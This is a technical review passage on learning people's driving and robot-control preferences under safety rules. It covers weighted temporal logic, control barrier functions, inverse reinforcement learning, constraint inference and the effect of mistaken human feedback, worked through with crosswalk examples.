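Karagulle and colleagues did not test a simpler remedy, in which a program checks each trajectory against the rule, discards those that fail, and lets an ordinary Bradley–Terry model rank the rest. This would also score 100%. They argue that a weighted formula has a further advantage, because existing software can compute a trajectory that satisfies it, while it is unclear how to use a generic preference model to design a controller. That seems overstated, since engineers do plan with ordinary learned utilities. A weighted formula is still convenient because it expresses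 both the rule and the preference.

### Fewer questions and missing rankings

In a follow-up from the same year, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues choose questions by information gain so that they can ask fewer. They keep a Bayesian posterior over a list of possible weightings and use the weighted robustness as the utility in a Bradley–Terry model. Participants in an immersive driving simulator judged approaches to a crosswalk and overtaking manoeuvres. The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used in training but 79% of those used for validation. The validation figure rose to 86% when the researchers counted only high-confidence results.

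All this assumes that some set of weights can express what a person wants. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, tested the assumption and found that it can fail even for a very simple rule. Their example has two inequalities joined by "and", and four trajectories with these margins:

| Trajectory | First margin | Second margin |
|---|---|---|
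| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Four trajectories can be ranked in 24 ways. The researchers list seven rankings that some choice of weights can produce, although working through the formula gives only six. Either way, trajectory 1 or 4 comes last. Someone who prefers a generous margin on one side to a compromise on both might put 2 or 3 last, and no choice of weights can represent that ranking.

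The repair is to write the rule as "the rule or the rule". Each copy then gets its own weights, which makes all 24 rankings possible without changing what counts as legal. Writing "the rule and the rule" adds just as many weights but makes no new rankings possible. An engineer's choice between two equivalent ways of writing a traffic law can therefore determine which passengers' preferences the car can satisfy.

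### Solving for the best weights

Random sampling finds good weights but may miss the best ones. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a problem that standard software can solve exactly, given enough time. The project page, *Safe Preference Learning*, lists it as a paper for ACC 2026, a control engineering conference.

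The difficulty is that weights multiply one another. A margin of 2 inside two nested operators with weights *w* and *u* contributes 2*wu*, and products of unknowns are hard to optimise. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log(2wu)=\log 2+\log w+\log u.$$

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the researchers first remove every part of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the final score. Suppose a rule requires something to happen "eventually", and the margins at three moments are −1, 1 and 2. With positive weights, the −1 can never become the highest of the three, so dropping it doesn't change the score. For trajectories that break the rule, the remaining numbers are all negative, and the method uses their absolute values instead. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which consists of linear inequalities and some whole-number variables.

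The new version also accepts rankings and demonstrations as feedback. It breaks a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of twenty trajectories counts as 190 comparisons. For demonstrations, it searches for weights that give the demonstrated trajectories high scores, but the researchers described this part without testing it.

In their first experiment, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions, then a third, while avoiding an unsafe one. The researchers made up answers to five comparisons, then reversed one answer, then all five. The three sets of answers produced three different routes. This shows that the method responds to preferences, but with so little data, one mistaken answer could also change the route.

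The second experiment used Formula 1 races at Monza and had little to do with safety. The formula combined starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and the distance completed. The researchers learned its weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 results and used them to rank the 2025 cars. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars ranked in the right order. For random sampling, this percentage is an average over many repetitions.

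| Cars and formula | Sampling, training | Sampling, 2025 | Solver, training | Solver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, full formula | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars, full formula | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| All cars, no lap times | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The solver always fitted the past races better, but it did better on the new race in only one of these three cases. Without lap times, it overfitted the old results, matching them closely but doing far worse in 2025. The researchers stopped the solver after four hours, so even its fit to the past races may not be the best possible. For a passenger who has answered a few dozen questions, weights that fit those answers more closely may not improve the ride.

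### Control barrier functions

A temporal-logic score applies to a whole trajectory. A *control barrier function* instead restricts what a system may do at each instant. The engineer chooses a function *h* of the system's state that is positive where the system is safe and negative where it isn't, such as the clearance between a robot and an obstacle. The system may then take only actions that satisfy

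$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive number. If α is 0.5, a robot 2 m from an obstacle may approach it at up to 1 m/s. At 0.2 m the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 0 m the robot may not get any closer. A robot that starts out safe therefore stays safe, as long as it measures the clearance correctly and moves exactly as commanded.

Engineers can add this condition to an existing controller as a *safety filter*. The controller proposes a command, and the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the inequality. A command that is already safe passes through unchanged.

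Real robots stumble and misjudge where obstacles are. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, allow for both kinds of error by making the condition stricter:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}-\varphi\lVert L_g h\rVert^2-a-b\lVert v\rVert\ \ge\ -\alpha h.$$

Here *v* is the command and *L*<sub>*g*</sub>*h* measures how strongly commands affect *h*. The φ term allows for imperfect movement. The *a* and *b* terms allow for errors in locating obstacles, and the *b* term grows with the size of the command.

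Too much allowance stops the robot from doing its job. If the three terms in the example above add up to 0.4, the robot may approach at only 0.6 m/s when it is 2 m from the obstacle. If they add up to 1.2, it has to back away at 0.2 m/s from the same distance, and it will never get through a narrow gap. Cosner and colleagues saw much the same in simulation. When they made *a* and *b* large enough, by their estimate, to guarantee safety under the worst errors, the robot stayed safe but failed to make progress towards its goal.

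### Letting a user set the caution

A user's preferences therefore determined α, φ, *a* and *b*. In each round, a four-legged robot tried three combinations of these values, and the user compared the runs for performance and labelled each one safe or unsafe. A program then updated its estimate of the user's utility and chose three new combinations, leaving out any it predicted the user would call unsafe. It used the same kind of test as the exoskeleton study ROIAL.

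The robot had to walk between obstacles to a goal at no more than 0.3 m/s. Cosner and colleagues ran the first 30 rounds in simulation, shifting the measured obstacle positions by 10 cm to imitate faulty sensing. They ran seven more in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, with the robot relying on its own cameras in both places. The 40 rounds comprised 120 runs. The researchers report only minor safety violations in simulation. With the final settings, the robot walked safely between the obstacles, including when they were arranged differently.

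| Preferred setting after | α | φ | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Laboratory | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Outdoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

α rose at each stage until it reached the top of the permitted range, which let the robot approach obstacles faster. The user may have grown bolder, or these values may have suited the real robot better. The paper describes only one user's satisfaction, so it doesn't show how much other people's settings would differ.

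*POLAR* (2022), a paper on a software toolbox for this kind of learning, describes the experiment as finding preferred settings "while still preserving safety guarantees". Cosner and colleagues are more careful, writing that they relaxed the requirements of a provably safe controller. They estimated that the worst-case guarantee needed a *b* of 0.485, but the search only went up to 0.05, so the user could not have chosen the guaranteed setting. The experiment had only the weaker assurance that any positive settings tolerate some error.

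Unlike weighted temporal logic, where preferences cannot change which behaviors are legal, this approach lets preferences determine how far the robot stays from breaking a rule. That is reasonable for a slow robot among stationary obstacles. At a crosswalk, however, this margin protects the pedestrian, so a passenger should not be the one to reduce it.

### What the rules leave out

A guarantee that a car will obey a rule is only as good as the rule. The stop-sign formula does not cover other road users, so a car that hit a cyclist and then stopped in the right place would still comply with it. Rules can also be too strict. If a formula forbids leaving the lane, the system can never learn to rank edging round a stopped vehicle above waiting behind it indefinitely, however many answers a sensible passenger gives.

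Defenders can reply that people can read a written rule, argue about it and add a missing exception, whereas a gap in a learned cost function may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay accept that their method needs experts to write the formulas, but they think the clarity of the result makes up for this. They suggest that large language models might one day translate ordinary descriptions into STL. Someone would still have to check the translation, because learned preferences could not correct a mistake in the rules.

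The weights are less clear than the rules. In the example with A and B, lowering the weight on speed made speed matter more, because "and" takes the lower score. Under "or", lowering it would make speed matter less. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues warn that the size of a weight is hard to interpret for this reason.

Faulty sensing is a more serious problem. The crosswalk formula requires the car to wait if a pedestrian is present. If the detector misses her, the condition is false and the car meets the requirement automatically. The margin is infinite, because Karagulle and colleagues give yes-or-no facts infinite values. The extra terms in a barrier function help when an obstacle is 10 cm from where the robot places it, but not when the robot doesn't detect it. A preference model without rules would also miss the pedestrian, so this is a reason to test the sensors separately rather than to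 give up on rules.

The late stop, B, is legal but still frightens people. The learned preferences are meant to rank legal behaviours like this one, but they can help only if the formula measures what bothers the passenger. Neither traffic rule includes braking force, so a passenger who hates abrupt stops can express this only through the weights on position and speed.

Adding a comfort limit on braking to the safety rule would be risky. Suppose the limit is 3 m/s² and a child runs out, so the car has to brake at 8 m/s² to stop 1 m short of her. That emergency stop now breaks the rule by 5 m/s², and driving through the crosswalk breaks it by 5 m, as in the earlier example. Both scores are negative, so their order depends on the learned weights. With weights of 0.01 on the gap and 1 on braking, the emergency stop scores −5 and driving through scores −0.05, so driving through ranks higher.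 Engineers who use this method should keep comfort out of the safety rule, for instance by checking the rule first and then using a separate preference model to rank the behaviors that pass.

Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues also argue that people are less likely to switch off a car that drives the way they like, so a personalised car that obeys the law would prevent more of the accidents that human drivers cause. That is plausible, but their experiments measured agreement with people's answers, not whether people left the system on. Such a car would also have to refuse drivers who want a rolling stop, and those drivers could still take over at stop signs.

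## Inverse reinforcement learning compared with preference learning

When a driver takes over from her car at a stop sign, she shows how she would have approached the sign. Engineers can treat her manoeuvre as a demonstration and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward from it. They can do this without asking her any questions, but they have to guess why she drove as she did.

### From demonstrations to a reward

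Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem in 1964, when he asked which objective a given control system was optimising. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with bringing it into reinforcement learning in 2000. Ng and Russell started from a policy, or from trajectories it produced, and sought a reward under which no other policy would do better.

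Many rewards meet that condition. If every step earns zero, all policies collect the same total, so the zero reward is consistent with any driving. The definition also does not allow for a driver who sometimes makes mistakes.

Ziebart and colleagues addressed both problems in 2008 with *maximum-entropy* IRL. They assumed that people usually choose trajectories with a high reward but sometimes choose worse ones:

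$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta R(\tau')}.$$

*R*(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, β is the rationality parameter from the Bradley–Terry model, and *Z* is the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory the driver could have taken.

Suppose the only possible trajectories are A, B and C from the crosswalk example, and the reward is a weight *w* times the gap to the crosswalk. On ten approaches the driver produces A eight times and B twice, so her average gap is 5 m. Fitting starts with *w* at 0, which makes all three trajectories equally likely and predicts an average gap of 0.67 m. With β at 1, the slope of the log-likelihood (averaged over her approaches) is the observed average minus the predicted one:

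$$5.00-0.67=4.33.$$

With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises to 0.433. The predicted average is now 5.4 m, which is too high, so the next step lowers *w* a little. *w* settles at about 0.335.

| | Gap (m) | Driver | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.433 | *w* = 0.335 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 80% | 33% | 89% | 82% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 33% | 10% | 15% |
| C | −5 | 0% | 33% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Average gap (m) | | 5.0 | 0.67 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

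The fitted model matches her average gap, but it also predicts that she will drive through the crosswalk on one approach in fifty. Distance alone cannot capture how much worse that is than stopping close to the edge.

With three trajectories, the predicted average takes seconds to work out by hand. A real car has too many possible trajectories to list, so a program typically has to find the best policy for the current weights before it can update them. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) say this repeated policy training is why most methods that learn constraints from demonstrations need so much computation.

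### One choice rule, different options

The maximum-entropy formula looks like the Bradley–Terry model with more terms in the denominator. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that both are cases of a single rule. A person chooses an option *c* from a set 𝒞 with probability

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\beta R(c')}}.$$

In a comparison, 𝒞 contains the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced.

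The fitting step is the same too. If the driver compares A with B while *w* is still 0, the model's expected gap is 3.5 m, the average of the two clips' gaps. She picks A, which has a gap of 6 m, so the slope is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. A program can compute this slope from the two clips without any planning.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for people's mistakes from the idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If an engineer knows only that someone's choices fall short of the best reward by a certain amount on average, the formula describes those choices without assuming anything else about them. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

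A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because it is a choice among more options. A comparison between two trajectories conveys at most one bit, whereas picking one of 1,024 could convey up to ten. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a goal without crossing a rug. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it shows that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out rewards that favour missing the goal, since the person could have stopped anywhere.

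In inverse reinforcement learning, the engineer has to guess what options the demonstrator had. If a parked van blocks the last 5 m before a crosswalk, a driver will stop 6 m short even if she would prefer to stop closer. A model that includes stopping at 3 m among her options will infer that she prefers large gaps. With comparisons, the engineer knows exactly which options the driver rejected.

The rule covers other kinds of feedback as well. Switching a robot off, for example, amounts to choosing a trajectory in which it stays where it is over one in which it carries on. Jeon and colleagues also treat the choice of feedback type as informative, because a person who uses the off switch has decided against a gentle correction.

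### Why does she stop at 3 m?

Suppose a driver always stops 3 m short of an occupied crosswalk. She may be obeying a limit of her own, or 3 m may be where the car stops when she brakes comfortably. Both explanations predict the same driving, so if an engineer starts by giving each a probability of 50%, a thousand more recordings of 3 m stops will leave both at 50%.

One comparison can help show whether she cares only about comfort or also has a distance limit. The engineer shows her two clips with equally gentle braking, one ending 2 m short and the other 1 m short. If she cares only about comfort, she has no reason to prefer either, so she picks the 2 m stop half the time. If she has a limit at 3 m and each metre past it lowers her utility by 2 units, she picks the 2 m stop 88% of the time, because the 1 m stop breaks the limit by 1 m more.

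If she picks it, the probability that she has a limit rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 76%. This doesn't prove that her limit is at 3 m, because someone who gradually becomes uneasy as the gap shrinks would give the same answers. The engineer would need safety labels for stops at several distances to find out where her limit is.

### What unlimited data would leave open

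*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines, for each kind of data, which rewards would remain indistinguishable even with an infinite amount of it. The paper assumes that people follow the choice rule exactly and that β is known.

| Unlimited supply of | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
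|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect driver | Any that keep the same actions best in the situations she visits |
| Demonstrations by a noisy driver | Shaping, redistribution, and any change in situations she cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping, and any change in situations no trajectory can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only changes to impossible events |
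| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Rescaling, sometimes other changes that preserve the order, and changes to impossible events |

*Shaping* adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it away again on leaving. If Φ(*s*) is the bonus attached to state *s*, the new reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose there is no discounting, and Φ is 5 at the edge of the crosswalk and 0 everywhere else. The car gains 5 points when it arrives and loses 5 when it drives on, so the total for the trip and the driver's behaviour stay the same. An engineer who read the learned reward step by step might conclude that the driver enjoys being close to pedestrians. A clip that ends at the crosswalk would reveal the change in reward, because it would score 5 points more than before, while a clip that ends further back would not.

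*Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose that when a driver brakes late and hard, the car stops in time nine times in ten and otherwise slides into the crosswalk. One reward function gives 1 point for stopping in time and −9 for sliding, and another gives 0 for both. Braking late averages 0 points under either function. The driver must decide before she knows whether the car will slide, so her driving cannot show which reward function is hers.

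On ice, where the car might slide half the time, the first reward gives a late stop an average of −4 and the second still gives it 0. A car trained on the second reward would have no more incentive to avoid late stops on ice than on a dry road. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on both an action and its outcome, a reward learned from demonstrations may assign any value at all to the car's actions wherever a new environment responds differently to them. Comparing a clip of a stop with a clip of a slide would distinguish the two rewards, since one answer is almost certain under the first and both are equally likely under the second.

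Comparisons of short clips leave little about the reward undetermined. This does not contradict the earlier result about the missing zero point, which concerned clips of equal length. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, which show whether the step is better than nothing. Few passengers would know how to make such a comparison.

The advantage also depends on people judging clips by summed reward. If they judge by regret instead, comparisons would not reveal these differences either, because neither shaping nor redistribution changes the regret of an action. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues studied, regret fitted people's answers better than summed reward did.

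Much of the ambiguity is harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that almost any of these data sources is enough to find the best policy if the car stays in the environment where the engineers collected the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only a ranking, which doesn't show whether a risk is worth taking.

### Reading prohibitions from what drivers avoid

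Some researchers use demonstrations to learn what is forbidden. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the task as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow. Scobee and Sastry's method assumes a known task reward, such as "reach the goal quickly", and looks for prohibitions that would explain why people don't simply maximise it.

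Adding a constraint *C* removes trajectories from the driver's options. This shrinks *Z*, so each remaining trajectory becomes more likely. For a set *D* of *N* demonstrations,

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\tau\in D}e^{R(\tau)},$$

as long as every demonstration obeys *C*. If even one breaks it, the probability is zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the driver did.

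Suppose that a reward for saving time predicts the following stops:

| Stops short by | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The driver stops at 3 m all ten times. A ban on stopping closer than 3 m would rule out stops that otherwise have 70% of the probability, making each of her stops 3.3 times as likely. Over ten stops, this multiplies to a factor of about 170,000, which is strong evidence that something keeps her from stopping closer.

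Banning the 6 m stop as well would improve the fit by a further factor of 58. If fit were the only criterion, the best explanation would be that everything she didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold. In their main experiments, the threshold was a reduction of 0.1 in a standard distance between predicted and observed behaviour. In this example, the bans on 1 m, 2 m and 6 m stops would improve the fit by 0.51, 0.69 and 0.41, so the method would add all three, and the car would learn that stopping 6 m short of a pedestrian is forbidden. More varied demonstrations would prevent this mistake, since a single 6 m stop would rule out the ban.

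Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers learned the task reward from people crossing the empty room, then looked for constraints that explained the volunteers' paths. The method detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and also marked three free squares. In simulation, false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations.

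Malik, Anwar and colleagues built on this work in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which alternates between training a policy and updating the constraints and can handle continuous states such as position and speed. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) learns soft constraints, which penalize violations without forbidding them. Soft constraints suit driving better, because a driver who keeps 3 m away on 99 approaches but stops at 2 m on the hundredth probably still has a preference worth learning.

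### When "never done" does not mean "forbidden"

A driver may never do something simply because she has no reason to. Suppose the model predicts that drivers will sound the horn on 1% of approaches to a crosswalk. Ten silent approaches would then match its predictions almost exactly, and a ban on the horn would make them only 11% more likely, so Scobee and Sastry's threshold would reject the ban. The same caution can also make the method miss real prohibitions. In one of their simulations, the rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, but the method didn't identify this rule because no one heading for the goal would have gone that way.

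A demonstrator may also avoid an action because she is unable to do it. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Their method treats both limits as constraints, which makes sense for predicting that car's behaviour. But an engineer who copied them into a more powerful car would be treating the acceleration limit as a safety rule, when it only reflected the first car's weak engine.

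A wrong task reward is the most serious problem for constraint inference. If the driver stops at 3 m because she likes gentle braking, and the assumed reward covers only time, constraint inference can only attribute her stops to a constraint. Lin and Brown object that the method assumes access to the reward behind the demonstrations, which engineers seldom have. In Scobee and Sastry's experiment, volunteers could first walk across the room without the obstacle, but nobody can record how a driver would approach a crosswalk if she didn't care about safety.

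It can also be wrong to infer that demonstrated behavior is allowed. Drivers who roll past stop signs show that rolling is possible and convenient, but a method that relies on their demonstrations will treat it as allowed. Karagulle and colleagues warned in 2025 that demonstration-based and preference-based methods both generally assume that people choose safe options.

### Inferring attitude to risk

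Most constraint methods assume that actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) drops this assumption. Its algorithm estimates a person's risk tolerance and the constraints together, in a single pass that also computes the policy.

A driver's safety limit is hard to separate from how often she accepts breaking it. Suppose she aims to stop 3 m short, but her actual stops follow a bell curve around that point with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. She then stops closer than 2 m about once in 44 approaches and closer than 1.5 m about once in 740. Her stops could reflect a 2 m limit that she accepts breaking at the first rate, or a 1.5 m limit that she accepts breaking at the second.

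Recordings from a wet road could show which limit a driver has. If the standard deviation doubles to 1 m, a driver with the 2 m limit has to aim for 4 m to keep her risk the same, and one with the 1.5 m limit has to aim for 4.5 m. Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity about rewards in general.

A strong aversion to risk can also look like a high estimate of harm. Suppose overtaking saves a driver time worth 1 point and has a 1% chance of ending in a near miss. If a near miss costs her 60 points, overtaking gains her 0.4 points on average, yet she stays behind. A model that assumes she goes by averages will estimate that a near miss costs her at least 100 points. A *risk-sensitive* model can instead explain her choice by assuming she treats a 1% chance as if it were 2%. The two models would then assign different costs to a manoeuvre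 that was certain to cause a near miss, because only the first has raised its estimate of the harm.

### What each method asks of people

Demonstrations can take almost no extra effort from the user. A car can record how its owner approaches each crosswalk on her way to work and gather hundreds of examples in a year without interrupting her. She would need a separate session at a screen to provide fifty comparisons.

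But demonstrations require skill. A passenger who has never learned to drive can still tell which of two stops felt better, and Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Limited skill also makes demonstrations ambiguous, because the recordings don't show whether a driver stopped at 6 m out of caution or because she finds it hard to judge distances.

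The greatest weakness of demonstrations for safety is that good drivers stay out of danger. Skalse and colleagues show that a perfect driver's demonstrations barely constrain the reward in situations she never enters. The main constraint is that the reward there can't be high enough to make entering those situations worthwhile. Her demonstrations therefore imply that driving through an occupied crosswalk is worse than stopping, but they contain little about how a car should behave once it is sliding towards one. With preference learning, an engineer can show her two simulated skids and ask which is less bad.

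People may also want a system to behave differently from how they behave themselves, as most of the students in the driving simulator did. For such a person, even a perfect reconstruction of the reward behind her driving would be the wrong reward for her car. Comparisons avoid this problem if she makes them as a passenger, because she then judges how it feels to be driven.

Both methods rely on a model of how people choose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit either a model that assumes perfect choices or one that assumes noisy choices. Jeon and colleagues add that if the model is wrong enough, a robot may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

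### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Since demonstrations and comparisons follow the same choice rule, engineers can use them together by multiplying their probabilities:

$$P(\text{data}\mid R)=\prod_i\frac{e^{\beta_i R(c_i)}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}e^{\beta_i R(c)}}.$$

Each piece of feedback *i* has its own set of options and its own β, so clumsy demonstrations can count for less than careful comparisons. The formula assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent of each other given the reward.

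Jeon and colleagues tested whether to ask for demonstrations or comparisons first. They used eight simulated grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing, in which the reward depended on the colours of the squares. A program chose ten questions in a row, each time picking the one expected to rule out the most rewards. The researchers repeated this for 50 different true rewards and measured how much reward was lost by acting on what the program had learned. The program learned a lot from demonstrations at the start, but they soon stopped helping. It learned more slowly from comparisons but ended up with a more precise answer. It did best when it could use both, starting with demonstrations and moving on to comparisons.

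According to Jeon and colleagues, Palan and colleagues had already chosen this order by hand for robot motion, and another team had done the same for Atari games. The order also suits the driver who stops at 3 m. Her recordings quickly rule out any reward under which she would stop at 1 m or 20 m, and a few comparisons can then test the remaining explanations.

The simulated users in this experiment never made mistakes and always gave the best possible demonstrations. This probably makes demonstrations look better than they would with real users, and more so than comparisons, because driving perfectly takes more skill than recognising the better of two clips. With inexperienced drivers, comparisons might become the better choice sooner.

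### Ranking the demonstrations

Another way to combine them is to have people compare the demonstrations. Suppose a driver has stopped at 1 m, 2 m and 3 m, and ranks the 3 m stop best and the 1 m stop worst. Ordinary IRL treats all three as attempts at the same goal and would aim somewhere in the middle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her ranking learns that larger gaps are better, so it can score a 4 m stop above all three, even though she never made one.

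Brown, Goo and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2019 in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Extrapolation is risky because, from those three stops alone, a model could just as well rank stopping 30 m short as best.

Papadimitriou and Brown use rankings to find constraints. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the method treats every demonstration in a better group as preferred to every one in a worse group. In their first experiment, sorting 180 demonstrations into three groups of 60 produced 10,800 comparisons. The method then searches for penalties that explain the sorting, using an on-off variable for each feature to indicate whether it is a constraint.

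The groups alone don't show how much worse "very bad" is than "bad". The researchers therefore require a minimum margin *m* between groups:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{\bar R(\tau_1)-m}}{e^{\bar R(\tau_1)-m}+e^{\bar R(\tau_2)}},$$

where *R̄* is the average reward per step, with β at 1. If two demonstrations differ by 2 and *m* is 0, the model gives the better one an 88% chance. With *m* at 3 the chance falls to 27%, and the difference has to grow to 5 before it returns to 88%. The dead zone that Li and colleagues proposed for safety labels works in much the same way.

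In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle steered around two regions with penalties of 10 and 100. An earlier method, Bayesian preference learning, also assigned penalties to two harmless features. The new method correctly found the two regions without margins, but it underestimated the larger penalty. The estimate improved once the researchers told the program that the step from bad to very bad was about four times as large as the step from good to bad. They calculated that ratio from the true penalties, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could supply it.

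Papadimitriou and Brown also compared their method directly with Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), which uses demonstrations without rankings. Two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, earned reward for running forwards but received a penalty if they passed a hidden boundary, 8 units along the track for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant. Each method had to locate the boundary.

| | ICL | Ranked groups |
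|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, HalfCheetah | 69.74 | 0.073 |
| Mean squared error, Ant | 103.37 | 0.20 |
| Running time, HalfCheetah | 5.7 hours | 55 minutes |
| Running time, Ant | 6.3 hours | 53 minutes |

In terms of distance, ICL was off by about 8 units for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant, which put the boundary close to where the robots started. The ranked method was off by less than half a unit in both cases. It was also six to seven times as fast because it never has to train a policy while searching. (The researchers call this an order of magnitude.)

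However, the two methods learned from different data. ICL received 200 good demonstrations, some of which crossed the boundary without being marked as wrong. The ranked method received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, labelled as such. The ranked method may have performed better mainly because it had labelled examples of what not to do, and ICL might have done much better if it could have used them. The demonstrations also came from trained policies, so no person had to produce or sort them.

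Few people would agree to repeatedly drive into a crosswalk on a real road to teach a car where the boundary of safe driving is. They could provide such bad demonstrations in a simulator, as the users of DROPJ did when they drove off the track on purpose.

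## Noisy and mistaken human feedback

Every method covered so far depends on people's answers, and people sometimes give wrong ones. Suppose a passenger wants her car to stop early at crosswalks, but when a program shows her the early stop A and the late stop B, she picks B. She could have picked B for several reasons, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What happened | What many more answers would do |
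|---|---|---|
| Near tie | The two stops looked almost equally good to her | Show how small the difference is |
| Slip or fatigue | She hit the wrong key or had stopped watching | Recover her ranking, but with differences that are too small |
| Inconsistency over time | She judges more strictly on days when traffic has frightened her | Produce an average of her standards |
| Hidden hazard | A parked van hid the pedestrian from the camera | Make the model surer of the wrong answer |
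| Misjudged rare event | She believes that the car can always stop in time | Make the model surer of the wrong answer |

The Bradley–Terry model accounts only for errors caused by near ties, because it assumes that wrong answers become rarer as the gap in utility grows. With β at 1, a passenger picks the worse clip 40% of the time if the gap is 0.41, 1% of the time if it is 4.60, and about once in 22,000 answers if it is 10. Slips don't follow this pattern, because a passenger can confuse the left and right keys just as easily when one clip ends in a collision.

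### What slips do to the utilities

Let *p* be the chance that she prefers A, and let the *flip rate* ε be the chance that she then records the opposite answer. She reports A if she prefers it and doesn't slip, or if she prefers B and does:

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon.$$

An engineer who ignores slips fits the utilities to *q* instead of *p*, so the gap comes out as ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]. With a flip rate of 10%, four kinds of judgement change as follows:

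| Judgement | True *p* | True gap | Observed *q* | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild comfort preference | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Early or late stop | 0.88 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| Clear safety judgement | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.892 | 2.11 |
| Stopping or hitting someone | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

As long as she slips less than half the time, the ranking stays the same, because *q* is above one half whenever *p* is. But the largest gaps shrink most. The comfort preference shrinks by about a fifth and the clear safety judgement by more than half. However terrible an outcome is, its fitted gap can't exceed ln 9, or 2.20, because she still picks it one time in ten.

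This makes the car trade safety for comfort more readily. Suppose the clear judgement was about a near miss and the mild one about a slightly smoother ride. It would take twelve such gains in comfort to outweigh one near miss under the passenger's true utilities, but only seven under the fitted utilities.

The table treats each pair separately, but the gaps in utility should also add up across pairs, and slips prevent this. If one trajectory beats a second by 2.00 and the second beats a third by 4.60, the first should beat the third by 6.60. Slips change these gaps to 1.42, 2.11 and 2.19, and the first two now sum to 3.53 rather than 2.19. No set of utilities fits all three gaps, so the fitted values also depend on which pairs the engineer asked about most often.

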